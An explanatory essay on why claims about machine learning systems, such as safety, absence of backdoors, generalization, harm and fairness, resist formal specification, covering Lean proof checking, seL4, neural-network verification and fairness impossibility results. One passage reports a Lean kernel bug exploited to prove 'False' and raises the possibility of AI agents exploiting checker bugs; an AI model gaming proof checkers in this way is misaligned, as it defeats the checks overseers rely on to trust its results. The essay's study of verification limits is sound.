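# Why claims about machine learning systems resist formal specification and proof

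## What does a machine-checked proof establish?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a formal specification, which is a statement of what the system must or must not do, written in a language with exact rules of meaning. Engineers apply it to compilers and operating systems, and mathematicians use the same tools to check theorems. Given a specification, a program called a proof checker can check each step of a proposed proof and accept or reject it, regardless of who or what produced it. This makes the method attractive for machine learning, where people want guarantees about systems that may be more capable than they are. But most of the claims they care about, such as "this action is safe", start out as ordinary sentences, which a proof checker can't process.

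Machine checking can do a great deal when a claim has an exact statement. On November 20, 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and it was about 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The Hindustan Times noted in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* that this is far too long for any human to check. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

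The statement of the Riemann hypothesis, unlike the proof, fits on one line: for every complex number s, if Riemann's zeta function ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. This line was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before anybody had a proof.

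### How the checker works

Lean represents each statement as a type. A type is a kind of object; the type of 7, for example, is "whole number". The objects of a statement's type are the proofs of that statement. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If a file contains such a function, f, and a proof a of A, then f applied to a is a proof of B. To confirm this, the checker only has to verify that the type of a is the input type of f. A proof of "For every whole number n, P(n)" is also a function, and applying it to 7 gives a proof of P(7).

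Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. The kernel takes the definitions and theorems in a file one at a time, and each may use only what the kernel has already accepted. For a theorem, the kernel computes the type of the proof object from the types of its parts, using fixed rules such as the one for applying a function. To compare two expressions that look different, it unfolds definitions and calculates until it can tell whether they agree. The kernel accepts the theorem if the computed type matches the stated theorem, and rejects it if it finds a mismatch at any step.

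Checking these steps takes no insight. The prover (here Alpöge and Claude) had to discover which intermediate results to aim for and how to reach them, while the verifier only has to follow the steps. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker, con-leche, accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in the proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Another, nanoda, took just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. A verifier can therefore be much weaker than the prover, and interactive proofs, in which the verifier puts questions to the prover, allow an even larger gap.

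The prover's honesty doesn't matter much either. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones and prescribes the same procedure for both. A trusted person writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem's statement and a blank for the proof, and the prover submits a solution. A tool called comparator then confirms that the two statements match, including every definition they use, that each chosen checker accepts the proof, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The Riemann proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

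### What remains to be trusted

A proof's trusted base is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. For a Lean proof checked in this way, the reference manual lists the comparator tool and its sandbox, the statement in the challenge file, the soundness of Lean's logic, and the absence of a bug that affects all the checkers.

Proof checkers can have bugs that let them accept invalid proofs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, made with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a bug, according to the developers' account that skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According to the Lean Language Reference's release note for *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), a malicious program could get the kernel to accept a proof of "False" even under comparator, and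 every other statement follows from "False". The checker nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both.

Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of the report, and the longer-term remedy was more and better checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 in a public collection. His own, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. Several independent checkers, two of them verified in this sense, agree on the Riemann proof, so the checker is now about the least likely place for an error.

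A mistake is more likely to be in the theorem's statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This compiles in Lean, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The mistake is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, and the failure to prove it would reveal the mistake. If a mistake instead makes the statement easier to prove than the real theorem, the result is a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

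A reader who knows Lean notices the zero at once, but longer statements are harder to check. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all those for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The Riemann hypothesis is among the easier statements to check, but it fits on one line only because Mathlib already defines the complex numbers, the zeta function and much else. The challenge file for Alpöge's five theorems, including the library material they depend on, came to 51,692 declarations.

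### Claims about programs

A proved claim about a system has the form "system model M satisfies specification φ, under assumptions A", where M is a mathematical description of the system, φ is the formal specification, and A lists what the proof takes for granted. A theorem of pure mathematics hardly needs M, since its subject already consists of definitions. A claim about a program needs all three parts, because the program runs on a machine and somebody wants it for a purpose.

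Take a program that sorts a list of whole numbers. M is a function that takes a list x and returns a list y. A natural first try at φ is "the output is in order", or y₁ ≤ y₂ ≤ … ≤ yₙ. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies this. An empty list has no two neighbours in the wrong order, so the proof is one line long and perfectly valid. Patching φ takes a few attempts:

| Specification | A useless program that still satisfies it | Its output for 3, 1, 2, 3 |
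|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return the empty list | (empty) |
| … and has the same length as the input | Return that many zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| … and contains only numbers from the input | Repeat the first number | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| The output is in order and contains each number exactly as often as the input does | None | 1, 2, 3, 3 |

The last version determines the output, because only one list is in order and contains the right numbers the right number of times. It doesn't limit running time, so a program that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds one in order also satisfies φ. For 20 different numbers, that program may have to try about 2.4 billion billion arrangements. If speed matters, φ needs another clause.

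The assumptions behind a proof can also be wrong. The model may treat integers as unbounded when the machine stores them in 64 bits, or assume that no other process changes the list while the program runs. A sorting program that returns its input unchanged meets the specification if the proof assumes that every input is already sorted. If the assumptions can never hold, every program meets the specification and the theorem is vacuous.

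Showing that M satisfies φ under A is verification, and a machine can check it. Judging whether φ is what people meant, and whether M and A fit the facts, is validation, which no proof checker does. In the sorting example, validation happened when somebody thought of the empty list. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, make the same distinction in *The proof is in the spec*. They say a checker cannot determine whether the model represents the implementation or whether the specification captures what its owners want. In their example, a queue shared by several processes, an engineer must decide before any proof can start whether the property of interest is memory safety, first-in-first-out order or something else, whether a request for memory can fail, and which operations nothing can interrupt. They think this is now the bottleneck, since AI has made proofs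 much easier to produce. AI can write the specification too, but it also makes errors there.

### seL4: a full specification of real software

seL4, a microkernel, is the best-known case of working software with a complete specification. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. seL4 has roughly 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and runs in drones and mass-produced electric cars. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), the first proof of its correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C code.

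The central theorem is functional correctness. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* states that the C code behaves as the specification describes "and nothing more". The theorem rules out whole classes of common faults, such as buffer overflows. On some processors, a further proof connects the C code to the binary that the machine runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

This leaves open whether the specification is a good one. Heiser says no proof can settle that, because what people expect of a kernel is informal. The seL4 team got closer by proving that, under the specification, an application cannot change another's data without authorisation, interfere with its access to resources, or learn its secrets. Each of these properties is also a formal statement that somebody had to judge. The developers still test verified code to find out whether the kernel's interface is what they intended.

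The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions in A. The proofs take as correct about 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors), some 1,200 lines of start-up code and the hardware itself. They also assume that only the processor and its memory unit write to memory directly, or that any other device that does so behaves correctly. The proof about secrets further assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can leak, which the Foundation says is untrue. The theorem is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which leaves out timing, so a program could still learn something from how long an operation takes.

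The record since 2009 fits this picture closely. The seL4 Foundation reports that more than 15 years of use have revealed no functional correctness defects in the verified code, but small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. A 2026 release described in the Foundation's *seL4 News* fixed more defects, some of which Anthropic had reported, all in parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover. These reports come from the project itself, though anyone can check the code and proofs for a counterexample.

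seL4 had one large advantage. Its specification is about threads, memory pages and access rights, and these are things that the kernel itself creates and keeps track of. Nobody had to define a word whose meaning lies outside the computer.

### Three claims without a formal statement

In an interview with The Peterman Post, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said that if you can express in mathematics what you care about in a program, you can verify it. For machine learning systems, the difficulty is mostly in expressing it in mathematics. Three claims recur in the following sections. The words in italics have no formal meaning yet.

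An AI agent is about to delete a folder, send an email or change a setting on a pump, and the claim is "This *action* is *safe*." To specify "safe", somebody has to define which outcomes count as harm, to whom, and over what period. "Action" is also ambiguous, since it may mean the command the agent issues or everything that command causes. If it means everything the command causes, M has to include a world model, a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings and how its actions change them.

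The claim "this code contains no *backdoor*" is hard to specify formally, even though the code itself is an exact object. A backdoor is, roughly, a hidden way to make a system misbehave that somebody put there on purpose. Whether it is hidden depends on who is looking, and whether it was put there on purpose depends on a person's intentions, which may leave no trace in the program. The same instruction could be sabotage, an honest mistake or an undocumented maintenance login. The claim is even harder to specify when the "code" is a trained model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no programmer chose.

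The claim that a model generalizes means that it does well both on the examples it learned from and on new cases. A formal version of this claim needs a measure of doing well, a threshold, and a description of where the new cases come from. The description is the hard part, because new cases may come from next year or from a hospital that contributed no data.

Such claims don't fit the form "M satisfies φ, under A" for four reasons. First, everyday words are imprecise, so no exact condition matches their use in every case. Second, people disagree about some concepts, so even those who could define them exactly would define them differently. Third, many claims concern consequences in an open world, and nobody has a model of everything an action might affect. Fourth, the systems' behaviour and the data they receive are partly random, so a claim that a bad event never happens may be false or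 beyond what we can prove, even if the event is very rare.

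## Can an everyday word become a predicate that a machine can check?

A predicate is a condition that is true or false of each object in some collection. "Even" is a predicate on whole numbers because its definition, "x = 2k for some whole number k", is either true or false for each whole number x. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asked how anyone would define "a car" this way.

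The question matters for a vehicle that passes camera pictures to a neural network, which receives each picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that researchers often use, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Nobody has written a predicate Car(x) that takes these numbers and returns "true" exactly when they form a picture of a car.

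Seshia advises starting with a specification for the whole vehicle. His example for an emergency braking system is G(dist(vehicle, object) > Δ), where G means "at all times", so the vehicle must always stay more than a distance Δ from any object. The formula has no terms for pixels or the network. It also helps to rank the network's mistakes. When Seshia's group tested an image classifier in this setting, some of its errors made no difference to the braking, while another was a hazard.

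This removes "car" from the specification but leaves "object", and someone still has to decide whether a drifting plastic bag is one. Seshia, Desai and colleagues add in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* that the constraints they can derive from such a formula show where to look for counterexamples but do not specify the network itself. Words are hard to specify for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

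### Recognition without a known rule

People easily recognise cars in photographs, but they can't state the rule they use in terms of pixels. Defining a car as something with wheels doesn't help, because the predicate Wheel(x) is just as hard to write as Car(x). A rule for recognising a handwritten 7 is also hard to write, although hardly anyone finds the concept of a 7 unclear. Seshia and colleagues think it is very hard, and perhaps impossible, to formally specify a task that mimics human perception. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes the same obstacle for verification tools, because properties that concern the meaning of an input typically have no analytical form.

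An everyday word can become a predicate that a machine can check when the system's inputs are already the quantities people care about. ACAS Xu is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has only five inputs, which describe the state of the two aircraft, such as the distance between them. An engineer can therefore write "if the other aircraft is this far away and this slow, the network must not advise a sharp turn" as a few inequalities. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool settled all 186 questions about these networks, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. If the same networks received camera pictures, an engineer would first have to define "the other aircraft" in terms of pixels.

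### Vagueness and open texture

A vague word such as "tall" has borderline cases. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) makes it precise by stipulating that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. The threshold is arbitrary, since nobody can see the difference between 1.834 and 1.835 metres, but a machine can check whether a height meets it.

For safety claims, it is better to set the threshold high enough to include every borderline case. The braking system has to brake when an obstacle is "near", and Δ replaces that word. If everyone agrees that anything farther away than Δ is not near, then a proof that the distance always exceeds Δ covers every reasonable reading of "near". However, the vehicle then has to keep clear of the borderline cases too, so with Δ set at 50 metres it could never drive down a city street.

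Open texture is harder to deal with. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in 1945, and his German term for it, according to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), was the "porosity" of concepts. According to Shapiro and Roberts, a word has open texture if there could be an object to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, because neither the way people use the word nor the facts settle the case. Waismann imagines somebody who has seen a cat next door, touched it and heard it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. It is then unclear whether it was a cat with extraordinary properties or was never a cat.

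Waismann argues that people define a word against the alternatives they know about. They distinguish gold from other metals and alloys, for example, and stop when the definition serves their needs. But every description leaves out some details, so the definition always leaves some possible cases undecided. A substance could pass every test for gold and also emit a new kind of radiation. If someone objects that such things do not happen, Waismann answers that "they might happen, and that is enough". More exact rules can remove vagueness, because people know where the borderline cases are, but they can't remove open texture, because people don't know where the next gap will appear.

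Many philosophers make an exception for words such as "gold", which they take to refer to real divisions in nature. They hold that gold is the element with atomic number 79 and that science will settle any strange case. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject this, but they point out that classification also depends on its purpose. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. Even if the exception holds, it doesn't cover things that people make, so it wouldn't help with "car". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes a different criticism, that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. This changes little for somebody writing a specification, who has to decide whether to count the giant animal as a cat even if the meaning of "cat" leaves the case undecided or people merely can't find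 out the answer.

A formal predicate classifies every case. Cat(x) returns "true" or "false" for the giant animal, and the proof checker accepts either. Open texture therefore never causes an error in a proof, but the definition can later give an answer that nobody considered. This is a problem of validation, and its seriousness depends on how often new cases arise. "Mother" was a stable word until medicine made it possible for one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child. A specification that covers a closed setting for a short time can ignore most of the possibilities Waismann raised, but one that covers a driving network for ten years needs to allow for new cases of "vehicle".

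### Context

"You can have up to eight of those a day" is ordinary advice to a healthy adult who asked about 500 mg paracetamol tablets, but following it could kill someone if the question was about sleeping pills or a small child. A predicate Harmful(s) that takes only the sentence s as input will therefore be wrong in at least one of these conversations, even if everyone agrees whether the sentence is harmful in each.

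The obvious repair is to add the context c as a second input, which makes the predicate Harmful(s, c). Somebody then has to specify what c contains. It must include the earlier messages, and probably the reader's age and health, which the system may not know. Participants in the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI* agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance, and a fault in one car matters less than the same fault in a whole fleet. One open research problem they list is developing languages that can express such requirements.

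### Local robustness

Since nobody can write Car(x), researchers often prove something about the network that doesn't require it. The most common choice is local robustness, which says that small changes to a given picture never change the answer. For a classifier f, a picture x and a radius ε, the claim is:

For every x′, if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f(x′) = f(x).

Here xᵢ is the i-th number in the picture. A common radius is 8/255. Computers usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so this radius lets each value move up or down by as much as 8 steps. A change of that size is about 3% of the scale and usually hard to see. But each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can then take up to 17 settings, so there can be about 10^3,780 pictures within the radius of a single photograph. That is too many to test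 one by one, so the claim needs a proof.

The leading tools construct a proof by calculating with ranges. If a neuron computes x₁ − x₂ and both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, its output lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The tool carries such bounds through the network, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the score for "car" is above the upper bound for every other answer, the proof is complete. Often the bounds are too loose, because they partly ignore that the same pixel affects many neurons. The tool then splits the problem into smaller cases and repeats the calculation. It can also search for a counterexample, which would disprove the claim.

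These tools now work well on moderately sized problems. Ladner and colleagues report that the winner of VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, settled 3,108. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was used in 18 problems, and α,β-CROWN proved the property in all of them.

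Transformers, the type of network behind language models, were harder. The competition's benchmark for image transformers used two networks, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters, and a radius of only 1/255. The winner proved 123 of 200 cases. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark is a poor test of such reports because its designers had removed most of the cases with counterexamples.

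A tool's success rate also says little about how robust the networks are. Ladner and colleagues give separate figures for classifiers that their designers trained to be provably robust. Each of the following three had 10,000 test pictures and up to 1,000 seconds for each:

| Pictures | Radius | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
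| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At a radius of 8/255, the network gives a correct and provably robust answer for barely a third of the pictures. A faster verifier could add at most 1.3 percentage points by settling the undecided cases. The rest of the shortfall comes from the network itself, which is wrong about more than two pictures in five and gives many correct answers that change somewhere within the radius.

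### What a robustness certificate leaves out

Suppose a network detects cracks in X-rays of bones, and one image shows a hairline crack that is darker than the surrounding bone by 6/255 of the brightness range. The network correctly labels the image "crack", and a verifier has certified that this label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 8/255. Painting over the crack changes each pixel by at most 6/255, so the network must still label the image "crack". That label is now wrong, even though the certificate is valid. Researchers call the altered image an invariance-based adversarial example because the network's output stays the same when it should change.

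Training the network to be more robust makes this worse, because the certificate then covers more pictures that should get a different answer. A smaller radius avoids the problem for this crack but allows changes that don't matter to alter the network's answer. The right region would contain all the nearby pictures that still show a crack and no others, but describing it requires the missing predicate. A radius is therefore a guess about where the true answer stays the same, and the verifier does not check that guess.

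The guess can't be right everywhere. Imagine a classifier that gives the same answer to any two pictures within 8/255 of each other. Any picture can be turned into any other in 32 steps of this size, because 32 × 8 is more than the full pixel range of 255. The answer can't change at any step, so a classifier that calls a picture of a car a car must also call a picture of a tree a car. The same puzzle arises with a heap of sand, which seems to remain a heap each time somebody removes one grain. Only a classifier that gives every picture the same answer can be robust in this sense around all pictures. Seshia and colleagues state a version of global robustness that requires only similar outputs for similar inputs, which can avoid the problem if the outputs are scores that change gradually.

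Many changes that matter in practice also lie outside the radius. *Science of Safe AI* points out that rain and fog alter a picture far more than 8/255 allows. Moving a car a few pixels to the left can also change thousands of values by large amounts. For such cases, Seshia and colleagues propose requiring semantic invariance, which means that the answer should stay the same if an object moves or changes size in the picture. This partly specifies how a classifier should treat cars without defining "car". But somebody has to describe the permitted changes mathematically, and verifiers may be able to handle only small ones. One VNN-COMP benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre.

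### Labelled examples as the specification

In machine learning, the usual specification is a set of examples. People label m pictures x₁, …, xₘ with answers y₁, …, yₘ, and the model f must satisfy f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i. This requirement is exact, and a machine can check it by running f on each picture. The labels also capture knowledge that no one can put into rules, since a person who can't define a car can still label ten thousand photographs.

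This specification has the same weakness that the empty list exposed in the sorting example. A program that stores the m labelled pictures and answers "frog" to everything else meets it perfectly. Adding local robustness helps little. There are about 10^7,398 possible pictures of CIFAR-10's size. If a network were correct and robust at 8/255 around 10,000 of them, the proofs would cover at most about one possible picture in 10^3,614. This fraction exaggerates the gap, because nearly all the other pictures are meaningless noise, but most new photographs of cars also fall outside the covered regions. Saying anything about those photographs requires a claim about generalization.

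The labels also contain unwritten decisions. Somebody decided whether to label a toy car, or a picture of a car on a billboard, as a car, and that choice became part of the specification. Seshia suggests specification mining, in which an algorithm infers a rule from examples. The rule covers new cases, but it is a guess from the data, and people have to judge whether it is what they meant. For pictures, the rule that works best is usually another neural network.

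### A learned model as the predicate

A trained network is an exact mathematical function, so it can serve as a predicate. Let g be a network that detects pedestrians and f the network that controls the brakes. The specification could then be:

For every x, if g(x) = "pedestrian", then f(x) = "brake".

This approach is called neuro-symbolic verification because it combines a logical formula with neural networks that supply the meaning of the formula's words. A related method uses a vision-language model, which is trained on captioned pictures and turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers. Car(x) then means that the numbers for x are close enough to those for the phrase "a photo of a car". Since 2026, VNN-LIB, the language used for VNN-COMP problems, has allowed a single property to involve several networks.

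Three benchmarks in the competition already rely on learned models to express part of the claim. The results are those of the winning tool, as Ladner and colleagues report them:

| Claim in words | What the learned model does | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A generated picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance | Estimates the distance from the picture | 8 | 12 | 21 |
| A classifier still recognises a handwritten digit when it slants | Produces the slanted versions | 64 | 8 | 72 |
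| A sentence stays in the right class when somebody rephrases it | Produces rephrasings and turns sentences into numbers | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |

In the last benchmark, safeNLP, the specification depends heavily on learned models. The benchmark's sentences include questions in which a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model and some simple edits produce variants of each sentence, and a second model turns each variant into 30 numbers. The specification requires the classifier to give the right answer at every point in the smallest box that contains all the variants in this 30-dimensional space. Some points may correspond to no sentence, or to one with a different meaning, so a counterexample may not be a real failure. A rephrasing that the language model did not produce may also lie outside the box, so a proof may not cover it.

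The obvious objection is that this only replaces one unproved claim with another. Under the theorem, f brakes whenever g reports a pedestrian, but nobody has proved that g reports every pedestrian. If g reported a pedestrian exactly when f brakes, the theorem would be true by definition and worthless.

The theorem still shows that g misses every pedestrian that f fails to brake for. If g had detected one of them, the theorem would be false. So if g misses one in 10,000 pedestrians on some set of pictures, f fails to brake for at most one in 10,000 on the same set. This is useful if people have better reasons to trust g than f. The detector g has one narrow task, engineers can test it on far more pictures, and it doesn't have to be fast enough to run in a vehicle. Engineers can also use it to check many versions of f.

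Whether g is simpler depends on the case. In safeNLP the relation is reversed, because the classifier that the tools verify has about 4,000 parameters, while the models that produce and encode its sentences are vastly larger. Another difficulty is that "for every x" includes pictures of pure noise. If g detects a pedestrian in one of these and f does not brake, the theorem is false for a reason that doesn't matter for driving. The first two benchmarks in the table avoid this by considering only pictures that a generator can produce. Their proofs then hold for real pictures only to the extent that the generator resembles the world, which adds an assumption to the trusted base.

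### Language models as judges of "harmful"

For a word like "harmful", the learned predicate is usually a language model that acts as a judge. The judge receives instructions, the sentence s and the conversation c, and Harmful(s, c) is true if it outputs "yes". Having the conversation as input lets the judge handle context better than any list of forbidden words could. Making the predicate exact requires fixing the judge's parameters, its instructions and any random choices it makes.

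Most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round, and two programs that run the same network can round differently. Ladner and colleagues report that this can change the verdict on inputs very close to a boundary, so VNN-COMP fixes the version of the software that evaluates each counterexample. A judge that is almost evenly split between "yes" and "no" could change its answer for the same reason.

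Checking one sentence then only takes one run of the judge, but proving that a system never produces a sentence the judge would call harmful is far harder. Language models have billions of parameters, and verification tools still leave many questions open about transformers with fewer than 80,000.

Even a perfect proof would be about the judge's verdicts, which people test against human ratings. Raters often disagree about harm, which limits what such a test can show. If 70 out of 100 raters call an answer harmful, two raters picked at random will disagree about 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen rater 70% of the time on such answers, and no judge can do better. A score of 70% could therefore come from a judge that predicts the majority perfectly, or from one that makes real mistakes on clearer cases.

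One can use the ratings themselves to define "harmful", so that an answer is harmful if at least half of a specified group of people would call it harmful after reading specified instructions. This definition is much more exact than the everyday word, and it states whose opinion counts and how many people have to agree, which the everyday word leaves open. A proof checker can't evaluate it, but a survey can estimate whether an answer meets it.

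## Which definition should be proved when people disagree about the concept?

Some disputed words, such as "fair", already have several exact mathematical definitions. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a tool whose ratings are equally reliable in this sense must have unequal error rates whenever the groups reoffend at different rates.

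### Two kinds of fairness that exclude each other

The proof uses four quantities, which anyone can calculate separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom it rates low risk.

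Northpointe's criterion, predictive parity, requires the same PPV in both groups. ProPublica's criterion, error rate balance, requires the same FPR and the same FNR.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool rates p(1 − FNR)N of them high risk. These people make up a share PPV of all the high-risk ratings, so the number of mistaken high-risk ratings is p(1 − FNR)N × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

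FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each of two groups, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and the tool has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
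| FNR | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| FPR | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A proof that this tool has predictive parity is also a proof that it lacks error rate balance. When base rates differ, a tool can have both only if its high-risk ratings are never wrong. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20% would add 120 mistaken ratings and cut its PPV to 50%. "High risk" would then mean an 80% chance of reoffending in one group and 50% in the other, so a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same rating differently depending on the group.

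In the data Chouldechova used on 6,150 defendants, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If PPV and FNR are equal for both groups, the identity makes the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. If a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, people who would never have reoffended serve an average of 2.4 extra months in group A of the table and 0.6 in group B.

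Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. They set three conditions: in each group, the share of people who reoffend at a given score must match that score (30% of those scored at 30%, for example), reoffenders must have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-reoffenders. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. A tool that nearly meets all three must be close to one of those two cases. The theorem also applies to scores that human judges assign.

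A proof checker would accept a correct proof of either kind of fairness. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a company that tells a judge it has "mathematically proven" its algorithm fair, although the algorithm meets only one of the three main definitions. The theorem would be valid, but the word "fair" would mislead the judge.

### Essentially contested concepts

Both sides already have precise definitions, so more precision can't settle this dispute, though it can settle one about a vague word like "tall". *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes a class of words for which such disputes are normal. People who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils usually agree on what the words mean and can examine the paint. But they may agree on every fact about the picture and still disagree about whether it is a work of art.

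Gallie's model case is a championship in a game something like skittles, with no points or judges. The team that plays best is the champion. One team relies on speed, another on direction, and another on spin, but every throw needs some of each, so no team can dismiss the others' standards as irrelevant. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions, know that others disagree, and can give good reasons for their choice.

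He lists four conditions for such a concept. The word must express approval of an achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and changing circumstances must be able to alter what counts as achieving it. People who use the word also know that others dispute their use of it. "Fair" fits well, since reliable ratings and equal error rates are both plausible parts of fairness, and the COMPAS dispute is about which matters more.

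The two sides may be using one word for two different things. Gallie takes this objection seriously, and answers that a dispute is genuine if all sides are trying to live up to the same original example. A specification can easily split the word by defining Fair₁ and Fair₂ in one file without confusion. But the court still has to decide which one to require, and the parties will have the same argument about that. Splitting the word is still useful because it makes clear that the argument is no longer about mathematics.

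Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, treat the problem as one of measurement, distinguishing a construct, which nobody can observe directly, from the formula used to measure it. For example, some US healthcare programmes used expected cost to find the patients with the greatest need for care. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less at the same level of need, and only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black. Here people could agree on the construct and use evidence to show that the formula measured it badly.

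Such evidence cannot decide between predictive parity and error rate balance, because they represent different constructs. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the choice between them is a debate about values, and that holding this debate in mathematical terms hides the choice from the people it affects most. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) argues that the field's whole method needs reform, because each definition captures something desirable but none captures everything philosophers mean by fairness or justice.

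The COMPAS case also has an ordinary measurement problem. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. If the police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, p is too high for that group, and a proof that takes p as given won't reveal the error.

### Harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) points out that many proposed safety specifications need a definition of "harm". The most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. This account gives strange results in two kinds of case, even though it sounds obviously right.

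In a case of omission, Alice thinks about giving Bob a set of golf clubs and decides not to. Bob would have been better off with them, so by the definition Alice has harmed him, although most people would say she only failed to benefit him. In a case of pre-emption, Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so by the definition Alice did him no harm.

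Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, repair the account by comparing each action with a default action that somebody chooses for the case. The expected harm of action a is the average of

max(0, U(default) − U(a)),

where U is how well off the person ends up. Taking the maximum with 0 stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss.

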